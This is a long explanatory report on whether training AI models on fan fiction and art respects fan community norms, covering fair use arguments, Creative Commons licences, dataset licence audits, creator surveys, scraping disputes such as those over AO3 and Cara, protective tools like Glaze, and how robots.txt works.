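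Fan scholars base their answer partly on profit. Most fans earn nothing from their stories, while AI companies charge for the stories their models generate. This argument works well against Sudowrite, which charges its users, but is weak against a free model. It is also hard to reconcile with the fan artists who sell prints and take commissions.

A second reason is credit, because a model's output hides the chain back to its sources. Black and Jacobs stress that this chain stays visible in fandom.

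Cisternino and Radillo (2025), in *(Un)Creation*, rely mainly on motive and effect. They argue that fans borrow to celebrate a work and build on it, and they cite research finding that fanworks bring value to the original. Developers, in their view, are building a product that replaces the works it draws on. They think the difference in motive and culture remains even when the model is free or open. This seems too quick, since a fan who trains a model on favorite stories and gives it to other fans may have much the same motive as a fan who writes a sequel.

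Power may matter more than motive. A studio has lawyers, income and a famous brand, and a fan story takes none of these away. The fan writer has the story and a reputation under a pseudonym. Gero and colleagues found that writers worried more about power imbalances than about the technology. If the weaker party deserves more protection, a fan can consistently write about Marvel's characters without permission and object when a large company trains on the result.

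AO3 hosts stories against novelists' wishes, so its supporters cannot consistently hold that a maker's refusal is always binding. They need a narrower principle, such as that a refusal binds people who profit, compete with the maker or hold much more power. That principle covers large AI companies but applies much less clearly to a student or a hobbyist.

Fans also depend on the legal doctrine that developers invoke. AO3 defends fanworks as transformative fair use, and developers defend training the same way. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the non-profit Authors Alliance's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A ruling that narrowed fair use to stop AI companies could later apply to fan fiction. Fans who want to avoid this have a reason to base their case on ethics and community norms.

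### Do models learn as people do?

Writers learn by reading and don't ask permission to be influenced. OpenAI and Microsoft argue in court that their models likewise "learn" from works without reproducing them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). According to Ohio State University Libraries, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case over books, found training on lawfully acquired copies highly transformative. He compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival works.

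One reply disputes the comparison between model training and human learning. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, rejects the claim that models take only information that copyright does not protect, and Cisternino and Radillo cite studies in which image models reproduced training pictures. Writers in Gero and colleagues' study said that influence works differently for people. A romance novelist said that a favorite book had shaped one of their own, but that it was "still coming through me". These replies depend on what models can do, and they weaken as output becomes more original.

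Scale is a stronger reason to treat AI training differently from human imitation. A person reads a few thousand books over many years and then writes a few more, while a company can train on millions of stories in one run and offer the resulting model to everyone at once. Communities that tolerate imitation do so partly because imitators are few and slow, and because many of them stay to comment, credit others and teach newcomers. Their tolerance need not extend to a model that removes most of the reasons for teaching newcomers.

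The amount of training data also weakens an individual writer's claim. One novelist described themselves to Gero and colleagues as "a little drop of water in a huge ocean", and with so much data it is hard to say what one story contributed or what its writer lost. The complaint therefore makes more sense coming from the community than from any one member.

Substitution is the other part of the reply. Creative workers' unions, in a brief that Kang describes, quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction writers would grow more worried about "us substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved. Supporters of fair use answer that authors have no right to be free of competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that *Bridgerton*'s author cannot stop readers from buying other romance novels. Human competitors can also take an author's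 readers, so substitution alone does not make training wrong. But it strengthens the fairness argument, because the people the product may replace supplied its material without being asked.

*Opt-In Art* (2024) tests part of the analogy. The researchers trained an image model without paintings or illustrations, then adapted it to an artist's style with a few examples. It did about as well as models trained on datasets rich in art. Developers may therefore need far less art than they take, which weakens any claim that they have no choice. But keeping work out of the large datasets may not protect an artist's style, since anyone with a handful of pictures can copy it.

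### The Authors Alliance and the case against licensing

Not all writers' groups oppose training. The Authors Alliance (2023), which supports authors who want their work to reach a wide public, told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is fair use, whether a company or a non-profit does it. It argued that training has a different purpose from the works themselves, and that a chatbot is no substitute for a book someone wants to read. It proposed applying the ordinary infringement test to the rare output that closely resembles an existing work. It also reported that authors use AI to find ideas, edit late drafts and write marketing copy, so rules that hinder training would hurt some of the people they are meant to help.

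The group called a licensing system "neither desirable nor practicable". If training is fair use, nobody needs a license. Even if it is not, datasets hold too many works for developers to negotiate over each one, most owners may be impossible to trace, and no suitable body exists to run a collective scheme. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, agrees that licensing content at internet scale is impossible.

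The Authors Guild's *AG to Copyright Office Require Consent and Compensation for AI Training* proposes collective licensing, in which authors' organizations would negotiate with developers and pass on royalties, with an exemption from antitrust law. Smaller deals already exist. *Precarity and Solidarity* describes one in which the publisher HarperCollins let nonfiction authors opt in to AI training for a fee of several thousand dollars, to be split between author and publisher.

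None of this helps fan writers much. Most do not want to sell their work, and their stories contain characters that belong to someone else. They want to be able to refuse a developer. The Authors Alliance's practical objections are strong against requiring prior permission for every work, since finding and paying millions of owners is hard, but much weaker against honoring refusals. Leaving out works whose makers have already objected is easier, provided that the objection reaches the developer.

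The fair use argument may also succeed in court without settling the ethical question. By late November 2026, the judge in the New York case had the final briefs on fair use but had not ruled, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). A win for OpenAI would mean that authors cannot stop this kind of training under copyright law. But people have many duties that no court enforces, and most fan norms were never law.

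### One story, three uses

Suppose a fan posts a long story on AO3 under a pseudonym, where anyone can read it for free. A university team puts it in a research dataset, a hobbyist trains a free model on it along with a few hundred other stories, and a company uses it to train a paid chatbot, all without asking the writer.

| Use | Credit | Not for sale | Permission | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
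| University dataset | Kept if each entry names the writer | Kept | Broken | Broken, though fans mind research less than some other uses |
| Hobbyist's free model | Broken in the output, though the hobbyist can list the stories | Kept unless someone charges for access | Broken | Partly kept if other fans are the users |
| Paid chatbot | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The university's entry can lead to the chatbot, though it looks mild. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the practice of training on large datasets with many copyrighted works to university researchers, and companies then adopted it. If the team publishes the full text, a company can download it and train a commercial product. The team could prevent much of this by keeping the text private or sharing it only with other researchers. Naming the writer gives them credit but also makes a pseudonymous story easier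 for hostile strangers to find.

The hobbyist breaks fewer norms than the company but may do more harm to this writer. A model can learn a writer's habits from a few hundred stories, while the same story is a tiny share of the trillions of words in the chatbot's training data. The hobbyist is also the most likely of the three to be a fan, in which case the community's norms apply directly and other fans can enforce them. The chatbot's training data includes very little from each writer but covers nearly all of them, so the chatbot affects fandom as a whole.

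The smaller projects have the weakest practical excuse for not asking. The hobbyist could message a few hundred writers over a weekend, and so could a university team with a dataset of that size. Only the company can plausibly say it had too many people to ask, and its use breaks all four norms.

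## Do attribution and noncommercial licences carry these norms into training?

Fan norms are mostly unwritten, but photographers, illustrators and writers can set similar rules for a work in a legal licence. Creative Commons (CC), a non-profit founded in 2001, publishes six standard licences. Each lets anyone copy and share a work without asking, on conditions the maker picks from a short list. People have shared tens of billions of works this way, according to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026).

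### What the licenses require

All six Creative Commons licenses include BY (Attribution), which requires anyone who shares the work to credit its creator, link to the license and note any changes. NC (NonCommercial) permits only uses that are not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. SA (ShareAlike) requires anyone who shares an adaptation to release it under the same license. ND (NoDerivatives) forbids sharing adaptations. A license can combine several conditions, so a drawing under CC BY-NC-SA carries the first three.

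BY and NC come close to the fan norms of giving credit and not selling. NC restricts uses by their purpose, whoever the user is, so a company can comply with it and a charity can break it. SA has something in common with the gift economy, since people who build on a shared work must share the result.

The licenses don't carry over the norm of asking first, because they grant permission in advance. A maker who regrets the choice cannot withdraw that permission. The licenses don't limit the audience either. In 2019 the press reported that a dataset IBM had built, largely from CC-licensed photos on Flickr, was being used to train facial recognition systems. ERCIM News, a European computing research magazine, reports that the dataset had over a million photos. Anna Tumadóttir, who heads Creative Commons, recalls in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that the organization responded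 by calling copyright "not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

In *Keeping the Internet Human*, Hollich (2026) reminds people who adapt others' work that a CC license covers only what the licensor created. A fan can put CC BY-NC on a *Star Wars* story, but the license applies to the fan's own sentences and plot, not to the borrowed characters.

### What compliance would mean in a training run

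Creative Commons has written guidance for developers who train AI models on CC-licensed works and want to follow every licence condition. It says that following this guidance probably means doing more than the law requires.

The guidance suggests that a link to the source of the training dataset could be enough for credit. It asks for a link to the individual work only where a system looks up documents while composing an answer, because those documents can be identified. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that other outputs are hard to trace to the works behind them, partly because the same information may appear in many training examples. A developer who crawled the web may know only a page's address, although the page holds one person's article, another's comments and a third person's photograph.

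The licenses allow credit in "any reasonable manner", so a link to the dataset may well satisfy them. But such a link gives an illustrator very little of what fans mean by credit. LAION-5B, for example, has no field for the artist's name, so a developer who cites it names no artists. Creative Commons has shifted its position on this. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), published two months after the brief on attribution, it said the missing credit resulted from developers' design choices and was not technically inevitable.

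To follow NC, the developer would have to avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the pictures to sharing the finished model. One NC picture in the ten million would therefore rule out a paid product unless the developer removed that picture. If a university compiles the pictures for research and a company then trains on them, the university's copying is probably noncommercial and the company's is not. The university cannot give the company wider rights than the photographers gave. If a company gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services, the test of what a use is "primarily" intended for gives no clear answer.

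ShareAlike raises the question of whether a model's weights are an adaptation of the works it was trained on. The legal study *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* finds that the answer depends on how lawyers read license terms such as "adapted material". As a precaution, Creative Commons advises developers who publish a model trained on SA works to release it under the same license. But a developer who used both BY-SA and BY-NC-SA pictures could not obey both licenses, because one allows commercial use of the result and the other forbids it. Rick Anderson, a university librarian, points out in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026) that in the United States nobody owns copyright in purely AI-generated material, so nobody can license such output.

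Following ND is simplest, since the guidance tells developers to leave ND works out of training.

### When the conditions do not apply

CC licenses apply only to uses that need the copyright holder's permission. If an exception such as fair use covers the training, the developer can ignore the BY, NC, SA and ND conditions. Creative Commons took this view before the current dispute. In its *Content mining* guide, it tells people who mine licensed material that they can disregard the conditions where they need no permission, though a website's terms of use may still bind them. Creative Commons set this limit deliberately so that its licenses would not take away freedoms the law already gives. Fan writers benefit from the same limit when they borrow from a licensed novel under fair use.

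Creative Commons holds that BY, SA and ND apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, while NC applies to every use that needs permission. A company that trains in private and sells access to a chatbot may therefore never trigger BY or SA, unless the chatbot reproduces a recognizable part of a work. NC would apply from the first copy the company made, so it is the condition most likely to stop a commercial developer, but it does not apply where a copyright exception covers the training.

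Creative Commons therefore advises against choosing a stricter license to keep AI developers out. Hollich warns that restrictive licenses make a work less usable for people "while doing little to prevent AI usage". Some open access publishers now recommend CC BY-NC-ND as a means of control, but that license does not let translators publish their translations. Creative Commons reconsidered its advice when preparing *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) and left it largely unchanged.

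The advice is sound for a creator who only wants to stop training that an exception covers. It is less convincing where the law is unsettled, because an NC condition might turn out to matter and a plain BY license doesn't have one. In TechnoLlama's *Creative Commons and AI training*, legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz goes further than Creative Commons and argues that the licenses themselves allow training without asking. Creative Commons acknowledges that people often interpret a CC license as permission to train. An artist who chose one in 2010 to help teachers and other artists may therefore have made the work more attractive to AI developers.

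Creative Commons considered writing AI terms into the licenses and decided against it. The licenses do not allow restrictions that go beyond copyright, and reusers rely on each CC license meaning the same thing everywhere. Its community is also split over whether any control beyond copyright is a betrayal or a necessity.

### CC signals

In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed a separate tool, CC signals, which would let the holder of a large collection, such as an archive, attach a machine-readable statement of what it expected from AI developers in return for using the material. All four versions asked for credit, which meant at least citing the dataset. One asked for nothing else. Of the other three, one added money or practical help for the collection's holder, another added money or practical help for the wider community that shares knowledge, and the third required the AI system to be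 open. Creative Commons described the idea as "manners for machines". The proposal relied on developers to cooperate, and Creative Commons pointed out that people mostly obey CC licenses although cases rarely reach court.

The education researcher Stephen Downes noticed at once that the CC signals proposal had no noncommercial option and no legal backing. Hundreds of people sent comments, and according to Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered*, many thought the signals favored AI companies, asked why there was no way to opt out, and doubted that polite requests would work on companies that already ignored licenses. Creative Commons had explained the lack of an opt-out in *Why CC Signals* (2025), saying that the signals were for people who wanted to keep sharing on some terms, and that people who wanted to refuse all machine use did not need them. It now added that it had designed this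 phase for holders of large open datasets, not individual creators. The proposal therefore did not help fan writers who wanted to refuse training or allow only noncommercial training.

By April 2026 Creative Commons had accepted the main criticism, that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". Anderson objected on different grounds the next month, arguing that people who put CC BY on their work have already chosen to give up most of their control over it, and that no later signal can narrow an irrevocable license.

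The current version avoids Anderson's objection by regulating access to a collection instead of rights in each work. Creative Commons's *Advancing CC Signals* (November 2026) describes a standard contract for organizations that offer their collections in bulk, for example as dataset downloads. The Wikimedia Foundation, MIT Open Learning and the Munch Museum were among those that discussed it in Chicago that month, and a public test version is due in early 2027. Creative Commons is also developing SourceConnection, a looser form of attribution meant to make an AI system's links to its sources more visible.

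A contract can set conditions even where copyright does not, but it binds only the developers who sign it. A company that can crawl the same pages for free has a reason to sign only if the bulk copy is better or easier to get. The plan also leaves the decision to whoever runs the collection. Creative Commons intends the contract to work for any collection, however its contents are licensed, so a fan archive could in principle adopt it and set terms for writers who may prefer to refuse.

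### How license terms get lost

Developers can respect a license only if they know what it is. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. With help from legal experts, they looked for the license each dataset's makers had chosen and compared it with the one shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers find data.

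The sites gave no license for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The team's own search cut that share to about 30 percent. Most of the licenses it found required attribution, and about a third had a share-alike clause. The team found 352 datasets that their makers had limited to noncommercial use, and the sites listed them as follows:

| Site | Noncommercial or academic only | Open to commercial use | No license shown |
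|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0 | 49 | 303 |
| Hugging Face | 87 | 113 | 152 |
| Papers with Code | 159 | 2 | 191 |

A developer who trusted Hugging Face's labels would have treated about a third of these datasets as free for commercial use. Longpre and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for the license on its data. Merging datasets made this worse, because people often replaced conflicting share-alike terms with their own, which were sometimes looser.

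The figures need care because the team counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a noncommercial license. Some of the 352 datasets therefore hold machine-written text. The audit also traced the terms set by dataset makers, most of whom assume that they alone own their datasets. If a maker had copied stories or posts without regard to their authors' wishes, the maker's license would lack the authors' terms even if the team restored it perfectly.

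The audit dates from 2023, but a larger one suggests the problem persists. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They checked compliance where all three carried MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, permissive software licenses that allow almost any use so long as people keep the license text and copyright notice. Of the datasets, 96.5 percent lacked the license text. Only 27.59 percent of models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices, and only 5.75 percent of applications kept the notices of the models they used. The study did not test CC licenses, but developers who fail to copy one notice file are unlikely to do better at crediting millions of artists.

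### Open-source code and Copilot

Programmers have written credit and share-alike rules into licenses for decades, and they follow them fairly well when reusing each other's code. Jewitt and colleagues found complete license documents in 74.2 percent of the applications they checked on GitHub, compared with 2.3 percent of datasets and 3.2 percent of models. They note that courts have enforced open-source conditions. The habit did not carry over to AI training, even though many of the same people work in both fields.

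In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, arguing that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced open-source code without the notices its licenses require. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. Their claim that the companies breached the open-source licenses as contracts survived. The judge then paused the case so the programmers could appeal the ruling on identical copies to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If that ruling stands, a model can output slightly altered code without its authors' names and not violate this part of copyright law, and the programmers would have to rely on the contract claim.

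## What have creators said and done about scraping?

Few illustrators or fan writers can afford a lawsuit like the one over Copilot, and developers can easily lose or ignore license terms. Since 2022, creators have mostly pressed platforms to change settings, locked their pages, sent takedown notices and altered their image files instead. Researchers have also asked some creators what they would accept.

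### What creators tell researchers

Gero and colleagues note that the Authors Guild surveyed 2,400 members at the end of 2023 and found nearly universal opposition to training without permission. That result does not show how many members would agree if a developer asked them, or on what terms.

Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 writers about the use of their work to train AI models. They chose writers who differed in genre, income from writing and use of AI, and looked for some on forums for people who write with AI. The sample therefore covers a wide range of views but cannot show how common each one is. A fantasy novelist would have considered agreeing to training if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but expected people to lie about their purpose. Several writers would gladly have contributed to models that support literacy, and one liked the idea of small models shared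 among friends. Most trusted only other writers to look after their interests.

Paying writers is difficult because each one's share of the training text is so small. Gero and colleagues estimate that one book makes up less than a millionth of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. One journalist did not want "a check for 23 cents". A novelist who had worked with language models suggested grants or a tax to offset the disruption, instead of a payment to each writer. Six writers wanted credit, but one of them thought nobody would read a list of 864,000 names.

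The writers also disagreed about how serious the threat was. One romance novelist had asked a financial adviser how soon they could retire, while another novelist saw no reason why anyone would buy an AI imitation when the author's own books were available. Most did not yet see language models as direct competition. Models have improved considerably since, so some writers may now be less confident.

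*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* reports interviews with 20 professionals: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. All of them wanted payment if someone trained a model on their work, although many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted the developer to ask permission first. They disagreed about credit. Some thought they were not famous enough for credit to matter, or that it belonged to their employer. Others did not want their name linked to what the model might produce. One designer said they would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on their work.

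Some of these answers depended on circumstances that change. One programmer did not mind AI training while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant once they threatened future jobs. A permission or refusal recorded once may therefore stop matching what the person wants. Employees also doubted that they could say no to an employer. The designer who worried about far-right images cared little what happened to work done for an employer, but would be "mad" if someone profited from their personal projects. Almost all fanworks are personal projects, so fan writers may object more strongly than these professionals did.

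Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Fanfiction in the Age of AI*, surveyed fan fiction readers and writers between May and July 2024. They received 489 responses, removed 332 that appeared to come from bots, and kept 157, including 90 from writers. Most questions were about stories written with AI. Forty-three percent of respondents opposed using more AI in fan fiction, 26 percent were cautious but open-minded, and two people were excited. About 83 percent worried that AI stories would flood the sites and overshadow human ones. Writers with more than ten years in fandom objected more to heavy use of AI than those with five years or fewer.

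Respondents mentioned AI training mainly in their free-text answers, where one reader called it "theft from actual writers". The survey therefore cannot show what share of fans would refuse it. Fans disagree about AI in general, since nine of the 90 writers accepted stories written entirely by a model.

### DeviantArt and ArtStation

In 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt launched DreamUp, a paid image generator. According to *AI Generated Content*, an article on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, DeviantArt at first opted every picture on the site into AI datasets unless the artist objected. Many artists took down their pictures and closed their accounts. DeviantArt soon reversed the default, excluding every picture unless the artist opted in.

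The artists who left lost their pages and followers on the site. Taking a picture down keeps it from people who later use a list of links such as LAION-5B, because the link no longer works, but it does not affect copies already downloaded. The conflict at DeviantArt continued after the new default. By mid-2023, Fanlore reports, groups of linked accounts were selling large numbers of cheap AI images there, and in 2024 the company used such sellers to advertise its paid subscriptions.

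Lin (2025) notes in *Hiding From Generative AI* that artists also protested on ArtStation, a portfolio site, and on LOFTER, a Chinese blogging site. In December 2022, artists filled their ArtStation portfolios with copies of a "no AI" image. Many game and film artists use the site to find work, so each protest image took space from pictures that could have got the artist hired. ArtStation took far longer than DeviantArt to change its default. Its new owners announced only in September 2026 that they were making protection against AI training the default, Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners*.

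### Fan writers lock their stories

The argument over fan fiction began with the discovery that Sudowrite, a paid writing tool, could produce details of the Omegaverse. Black and Jacobs date the discovery to 2023, but Fanlore traces it to a Reddit post of December 1, 2022, which drew some 500 comments. The poster had typed a sentence about someone called Steve in a society of "alphas and omegas", and Sudowrite continued it with characters named Tony and Bucky, apparently treating Steve as Steve Rogers, Marvel's Captain America. Some fans responded by writing Omegaverse stories for a protest event called Knot In My Name.

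In April 2023, *The Washington Post* published an analysis of C4, a dataset that Google built from Common Crawl. According to Fanlore, AO3 ranked 516th among the websites in C4, with 8.2 million tokens, and the story site Wattpad ranked 287th, with 12 million. FanFiction.net did not appear, possibly because it blocks crawlers. AO3's share is about 60 novels' worth of text, a small part of a site with millions of stories. But C4 came from a single crawl, and developers have used many others.

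Many fans restricted their stories to logged-in readers. The Organization for Transformative Works recommends this as some protection against large-scale scraping but warns that it will not stop every scraper. Writers who do this lose some readers and comments.

In May 2023 fans criticized AO3 itself after the organization that runs it published an excerpt from an interview about AI and fan fiction with Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired its legal committee. Many readers took the excerpt as approval of scraping. Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content* calls Rosenblatt's stance moderate, but the excerpt appeared in the first week of a Hollywood writers' strike whose demands included limits on AI.

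The organization answered with the statement that told users about Common Crawl. It also said that its legal committee had urged the US Copyright Office to let people opt out of training, and that AO3 would keep accepting stories made with AI. Neither position satisfied the angriest commenters. One wrote that an opt-out puts all the work on writers, some of whom have died or don't know their stories were used, and that the organization should ask only for "clear and ethical OPT IN". Another said they would stop supporting the organization. Writers threatened to pull their stories from the site, according to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*. Other users defended the policy on AI stories, arguing that nobody can reliably detect them and that a ban would only make people stop labeling them.

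### Hunting for copies

WordStream, the for-profit site whose owner took hundreds of AO3 stories in late 2024, posed a more familiar problem. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* lists similar disputes going back to 2010, including one over the site Ebooks Tree in 2015 and one over Lore.fm in May 2024. Because WordStream displayed the stories, writers could see exactly what the owner had taken and ask for it back, but they can do neither when their stories are in a model's training data.

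In early April 2025, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, nyuuzyou uploaded a dataset of work scraped from AO3 to Hugging Face. It was meant for AI training, but anyone could inspect it. PaperDemon, a site for art and writing, broke the news on April 15. According to Fanlore, the same user had scraped seven sites in all, taking 49,382 artworks and 2,950 written pieces from PaperDemon alone. A Tumblr user soon built a search engine where writers could look up their usernames.

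Getting a dataset removed took work. Artfol, another of the seven sites, published instructions that told artists to open a Hugging Face account, find the dataset's page, report it for copyright infringement and write a message with the names they posted under. A formal takedown notice under US copyright law requires more, including a signature and contact details, which is a real burden for fans who write under pseudonyms.

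By April 23, Hugging Face had deleted or disabled every dataset in response to the notices. By then, nyuuzyou had also put the data on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and on a personal website hosted in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the one in Russia stayed up. The AO3 dataset's page on Hugging Face shows 2,244 downloads in one month. That count may include several downloads by the same person, but it suggests that copies had already spread.

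The two sides argued at length on Hugging Face's discussion pages. One defender of the dataset argued that the Organization for Transformative Works had no right to send notices because it does not own the stories. This person conceded that individual writers could send them, but said the dataset was fair use anyway. Another compared the protest to attacking a local clinic with a flamethrower out of anger at drug companies, because it hurt small open projects while large companies kept their data secret. This second point has some force, since fans could object to nyuuzyou's dataset only because it was public, but it does not show that the writers were wrong to object. One writer replied that people who scrape without consent are "anti-writer" even if they call themselves "pro-information".

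Some fans proposed reporting the foreign copies to the Chinese and Russian authorities for their LGBTQ content, even though those governments censor the kind of story the fans were trying to protect. Many others locked their stories.

Such disputes also occur outside English-speaking fandom. In May 2024, Anime News Network (2024) checked a 65-gigabyte dataset from the group RyokoAI and found text from Shōsetsuka ni Narō, a Japanese site for amateur novels, in at least five of its 21 segments. Japanese publishers often pick up stories from the site, so its writers may stand to lose future income as well as readers. In March, Japanese artists and voice actors had started a hashtag campaign against unauthorized AI training and generation, and a petition for new laws followed in June.

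### Cara

Many artists who distrusted the large platforms moved to Cara, a site that the Singaporean photographer Zhang Jingna built to keep AI-generated pictures out. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would train its image generator on pictures from Facebook and Instagram, Cara grew from 40,000 users to more than a million, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. The site automatically adds NoAI tags to show AI companies that the artist does not agree to scraping.

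Scrapers hit Cara three times in August 2026. The first collected about 12 million images, and AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) reports that the person responsible, an AI enthusiast, called it a "fun project". The images took up just over 12 terabytes, and scraping them cost less than $10, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026).

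A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, sets out what each scrape took:

| Date | What the scraper collected |
|---|---|
| August 13 | About 12 million images |
| August 15 | About 9 million links to images |
| August 22 | About 123,000 images, with users' names, locations, comments and posts |

Cara had robots.txt rules, anti-bot measures and terms of use that forbid unauthorized scraping. It had also stayed out of federated services, networks in which separate sites exchange posts, to make its position unmistakable. Zhang told PetaPixel that this choice had made the site unpopular with some artists. Cara's success also made it an easier target, because artists had gathered their human-made work in one place, where one person could copy millions of images in a single project.

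The three scrapes needed different remedies. The first scraper apologized and deleted the data. The second dataset appeared on Hugging Face, which declined to remove it because the dataset held only links to public pictures, not copies. LAION makes a similar argument about its own datasets. The third scrape exposed personal details as well as art. Cara has been raising money for legal advice, and *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) describes the stress and expense for Zhang.

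Zhang and the first scraper are now building a tool called Lantern. An artist would create a digital fingerprint of each picture, which nobody could use to reconstruct the picture. Lantern would then check newly published image datasets for matches and send the artist a link to any it found. Its developers have not said how many matches it will catch or when it will open. It would miss private datasets, which include most of what large companies train on.

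### Altering the picture

Cara also offers its users Glaze, a program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023. Glaze makes small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that mislead a model about its style. For example, the model may process a charcoal portrait as something closer to an abstract painting. A model trained on an artist's glazed pictures should then produce poor imitations. The same group's Nightshade misleads a model about a picture's subject. A model trained on enough altered pictures of cows may draw handbags when a user asks for a cow.

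Glaze protects a particular artist from imitators, while Nightshade is meant to make scraping risky for developers who ignore refusals. Neither program stops anyone from downloading a picture. In their own tests, the researchers found that Glaze effectively prevented style copying.

However, other researchers later found that a determined copier can undo much of the protection with fairly simple steps, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an image model. Some have trained programs to detect and remove the changes. Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose a method when they post a picture, while anyone who saves the file can attack it years later with better tools. They also have to spend time processing each image, which sometimes leaves faint marks. Glaze still makes casual copying harder, but an artist who posts more freely because of it may be taking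 a larger risk than before.

### Bans on AI-made work

Many communities have also banned or restricted AI-made work. Some fan art conventions ban it, as do many gift exchanges, in which fans make works for each other. According to Fanlore, the fan fiction archive SquidgeWorld does not allow it, the character-art site Toyhouse removes it, and the Japanese art site Pixiv requires a label and forbids it in paid commissions. These rules protect a space for human makers, and some also save volunteers time, but they do not keep anyone's work out of a training set. A writer interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* observed that small magazines tend to have the strictest rules because unpaid staff run them. The magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a time after receiving a large number of AI-written stories. One of Gero and colleagues' interviewees thought the closure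 hurt new writers most.

The bans do the most harm to people wrongly suspected of breaking them. In 2023 a bot left comments on thousands of AO3 stories claiming that AI had written the stories. The comic artist David Revoy draws every piece by hand and shares time-lapse recordings of the work. Commenters still accuse or suspect Revoy of using AI, and *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of their comments. Revoy has posted art online for more than 20 years and believes that developers trained AI models on it without consent. If so, some of the resemblance that commenters notice may come from models imitating Revoy.

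Since late June 2026 an anonymous account has promoted an AO3 skin, a custom page style, that turns a story red if its code contains a marker left by text pasted from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. AInauten's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI* points out that the skin detects the marker, not the writing style, so it can miss AI text pasted another way and could flag a writer who only used Claude to correct spelling. In the survey by Alfassi and colleagues, about 83 percent of respondents were willing to read stories whose writers had used AI only for spelling and grammar. Ellipsus, a company that makes a writing tool, argues that loud hostility probably leads other fans to hide their use of AI, so readers who want to avoid AI stories cannot filter them out.

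### Notices in books

Books can also carry a printed refusal. A book's copyright page often forbids unauthorized copying, and some publishers now add a sentence about AI. In October 2024 Penguin Random House, the largest trade publisher, began to state in its books that nobody may use them to train AI systems. Copyright exists without such a notice, but the sentence makes the refusal explicit. Whether it has legal force depends on the country.

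The notice costs publishers and authors almost nothing, but it only works if somebody reads it. People who assemble a dataset from thousands of book files do not normally check each copyright page, and those who use pirated copies have already ignored a broader prohibition. Adding the notice to next year's edition also does nothing about copies already in a dataset such as Books3. The agent of the novelist who complained about Books3 had received the same email dozens of times that week, and answered that there was no way to opt out.

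## How do robots.txt and the newer opt-out signals work?

Website owners can use an opt-out signal, which is a refusal in a fixed format that programs can read. The usual one is robots.txt, which the web developer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, when careless crawlers were overloading web servers. Crawler operators followed it as an informal convention for almost three decades. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, RFC 9309.

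Koster meant robots.txt to direct traffic. Its rules specify which pages a program may fetch, but they cannot specify what its operator may do with the pages afterwards. Site owners can use it to refuse AI training only where a developer has a separate name for its training crawler, as OpenAI has had since 2023, when it published instructions for blocking GPTBot. Most of the newer signals are attempts to refuse such use directly.

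### How a crawler finds its rules

The owner puts the file at the top of the site, for example at example.com/robots.txt, and a crawler that follows the standard requests it before any other page. The file is divided into groups, each of which starts with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by Disallow and Allow lines that give paths on the site.

The crawler looks for a group under its own name, ignoring capitalization. If several groups carry that name, it combines their rules. If none does, it uses the group under an asterisk. If the file has no asterisk group either, the crawler may fetch everything.

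The crawler compares a page's path with each rule in its group and follows the longest matching rule. If an artist disallows /art/ but allows /art/prints/, the crawler may open pages in the prints folder but nothing else under /art/. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule match at the same length, the Allow rule applies. The crawler may also open any page that matches no rule.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch anything from a site that has no robots.txt. If a server error prevents the crawler from reading the file, it must at first stay out of the whole site. If the error lasts long enough, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing. Crawlers should not normally rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal may not take effect for about a day.

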